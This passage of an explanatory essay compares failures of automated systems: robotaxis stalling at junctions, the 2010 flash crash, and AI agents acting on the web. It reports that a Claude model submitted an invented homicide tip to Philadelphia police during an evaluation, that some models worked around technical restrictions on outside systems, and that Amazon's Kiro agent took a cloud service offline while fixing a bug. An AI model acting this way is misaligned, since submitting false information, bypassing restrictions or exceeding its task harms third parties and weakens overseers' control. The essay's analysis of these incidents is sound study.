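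In the Atlanta case, the car apparently failed to recognise that the school bus was loading or unloading. Assertive driving isn't needed to explain that violation, although it made news in the same months as the school-bus violations. Assertive driving also didn't prevent the stoppages in December 2025. A car that takes its turn sooner at an ordinary junction can still get stuck when it needs an answer from a person.

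Regulators have mostly responded to particular violations and haven't set a standard for how assertive a car may be. Such a standard would be hard to write because a rule against creeping forward at a four-way stop, for example, would forbid one of the few signals a driverless car can give.

### A police tip with no sender

On the night of July 18, 2026, the Philadelphia police received a tip through a website about unsolved murders. The sender wrote that they might have information about a case and that they recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The sender asked the police to get in touch.

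An AI model made up a homicide tip and sent it to Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reconstructs the case from Anthropic's report and press coverage. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit filling in forms. The page the model was working from contained no description of a suspect for anyone to match. The model left the name and contact fields blank, so the police couldn't have replied even if they had believed the tip.

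The police never had to decide what to do about the false tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they later found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, ten weeks after it happened, and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

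Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of unintended behaviour, some of it on government websites. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. In some other cases, Claude models worked around technical restrictions on outside systems to finish a task. Anthropic thinks the model in the Philadelphia case was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

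That explanation is plausible and matters for judging the model, but it makes little difference to the police, who objected that software had presented invented information as if it came from a person who knew something about a murder. Detectives assume that anyone who writes to a tip line has at least seen or heard something, or is deliberately lying. Software that fills in the form as an exercise fits neither case, and detectives have no experience of spotting it.

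The police were lucky that the tip looked like spam. A more capable model might have written a more convincing one. Because the tip was labeled spam, nobody investigated its source either, so only the company that had made the mistake was likely to discover it.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It says its new tools blocked every case in the report in tests, and it is also changing how it trains its models. Cutting off access is the most dependable of these measures because it doesn't depend on anyone listing the forbidden actions in advance, but it can't be permanent for agents meant to use the web.

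Another software agent harmed people who had never used it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which was supposed to fix a bug, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. They argue that what people can notice, stop or undo depends heavily on how much an agent does between human checks, so the same model can fail in different ways depending on how a company deploys it. In Philadelphia, no human checked the invented tip before it reached the police.

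### The market crash of May 6, 2010

Sixteen years earlier, automated and human traders had reacted to each other with much larger consequences. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

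At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand and with attention to price, had taken more than five hours.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within moments. They soon began trading the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. These trades counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

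A simplified model shows how strong this feedback can be. Let B be the other trading per minute, s the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, and n the number of times traders resell each of them. The program's sales in the next minute are

0.09 × (B + (1 + n)·s)

If the contracts are never resold, the program's selling pace settles at about 10% of B. If each is resold five times, the pace settles at nearly 20%. If each is resold more than about ten times, the pace never settles and the program sells more every minute. As in a line of cars, a reaction that looks moderate by itself becomes unstable when others pass it on strongly enough.

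At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to recover.

A second crisis hit individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders then matched placeholder bids that no one had expected to be filled, and a few shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few moments earlier.

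The two kinds of pause had opposite effects because the exchange stopped buyers and sellers together, while the firms withdrew separately and left the sellers in the market. The robotaxis in San Francisco were more like the firms, because each one stopped as a precaution when everyone else was still trying to get through the junction.

The regulators afterwards introduced trading pauses for individual shares and banned the placeholder quotes. Their account of the cause is disputed. The exchange's operator argued that the fund's sale was too small a part of the trading to explain the crash, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader who had placed large orders that day with no intention of completing them. The trader pleaded guilty the following year. The authorities took five years to identify a participant they considered important, even though the market records every order.

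### The encounters nobody counts

In most of the road cases, someone nearby had information the machine needed. Drivers could see that a dark junction was clear, and the firefighters knew where their hoses were, but they had no quick way to tell the car. In Philadelphia, the people instead lacked a vital fact, that no witness existed. More accurate predictions of human behaviour wouldn't have solved either problem.

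These cases became known because they were unusual, embarrassing or caught on camera, so they shouldn't be used to estimate a failure rate. Waymo says its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals during the San Francisco power cut. Counts of successes like this are rare, but the company gave no matching count of failures. If the cars had failed at 1% as many signals, they would have blocked the road 70 times.

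Wang and colleagues had a similar difficulty with software agents. They found 695 incidents in two public collections, then checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out. Of these, 23 should have been included, which suggests that they missed about 230. The collections are also incomplete. In a small comparison of incidents with "agent" in the title, one collection had 20, the other had 16, and only six appeared in both. If the collections had gathered cases independently, there would have been about 53 such incidents, and together they recorded 30. The true number is probably higher, because both rely on press reports and so tend to miss the same little-publicized cases.

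Companies keep the logs, so they could supply much of the missing information. Waymo could publish how often its cars request help and how long they wait for it. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic's report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a false form occurs once in a hundred runs or once in ten million, which would call for very different responses.
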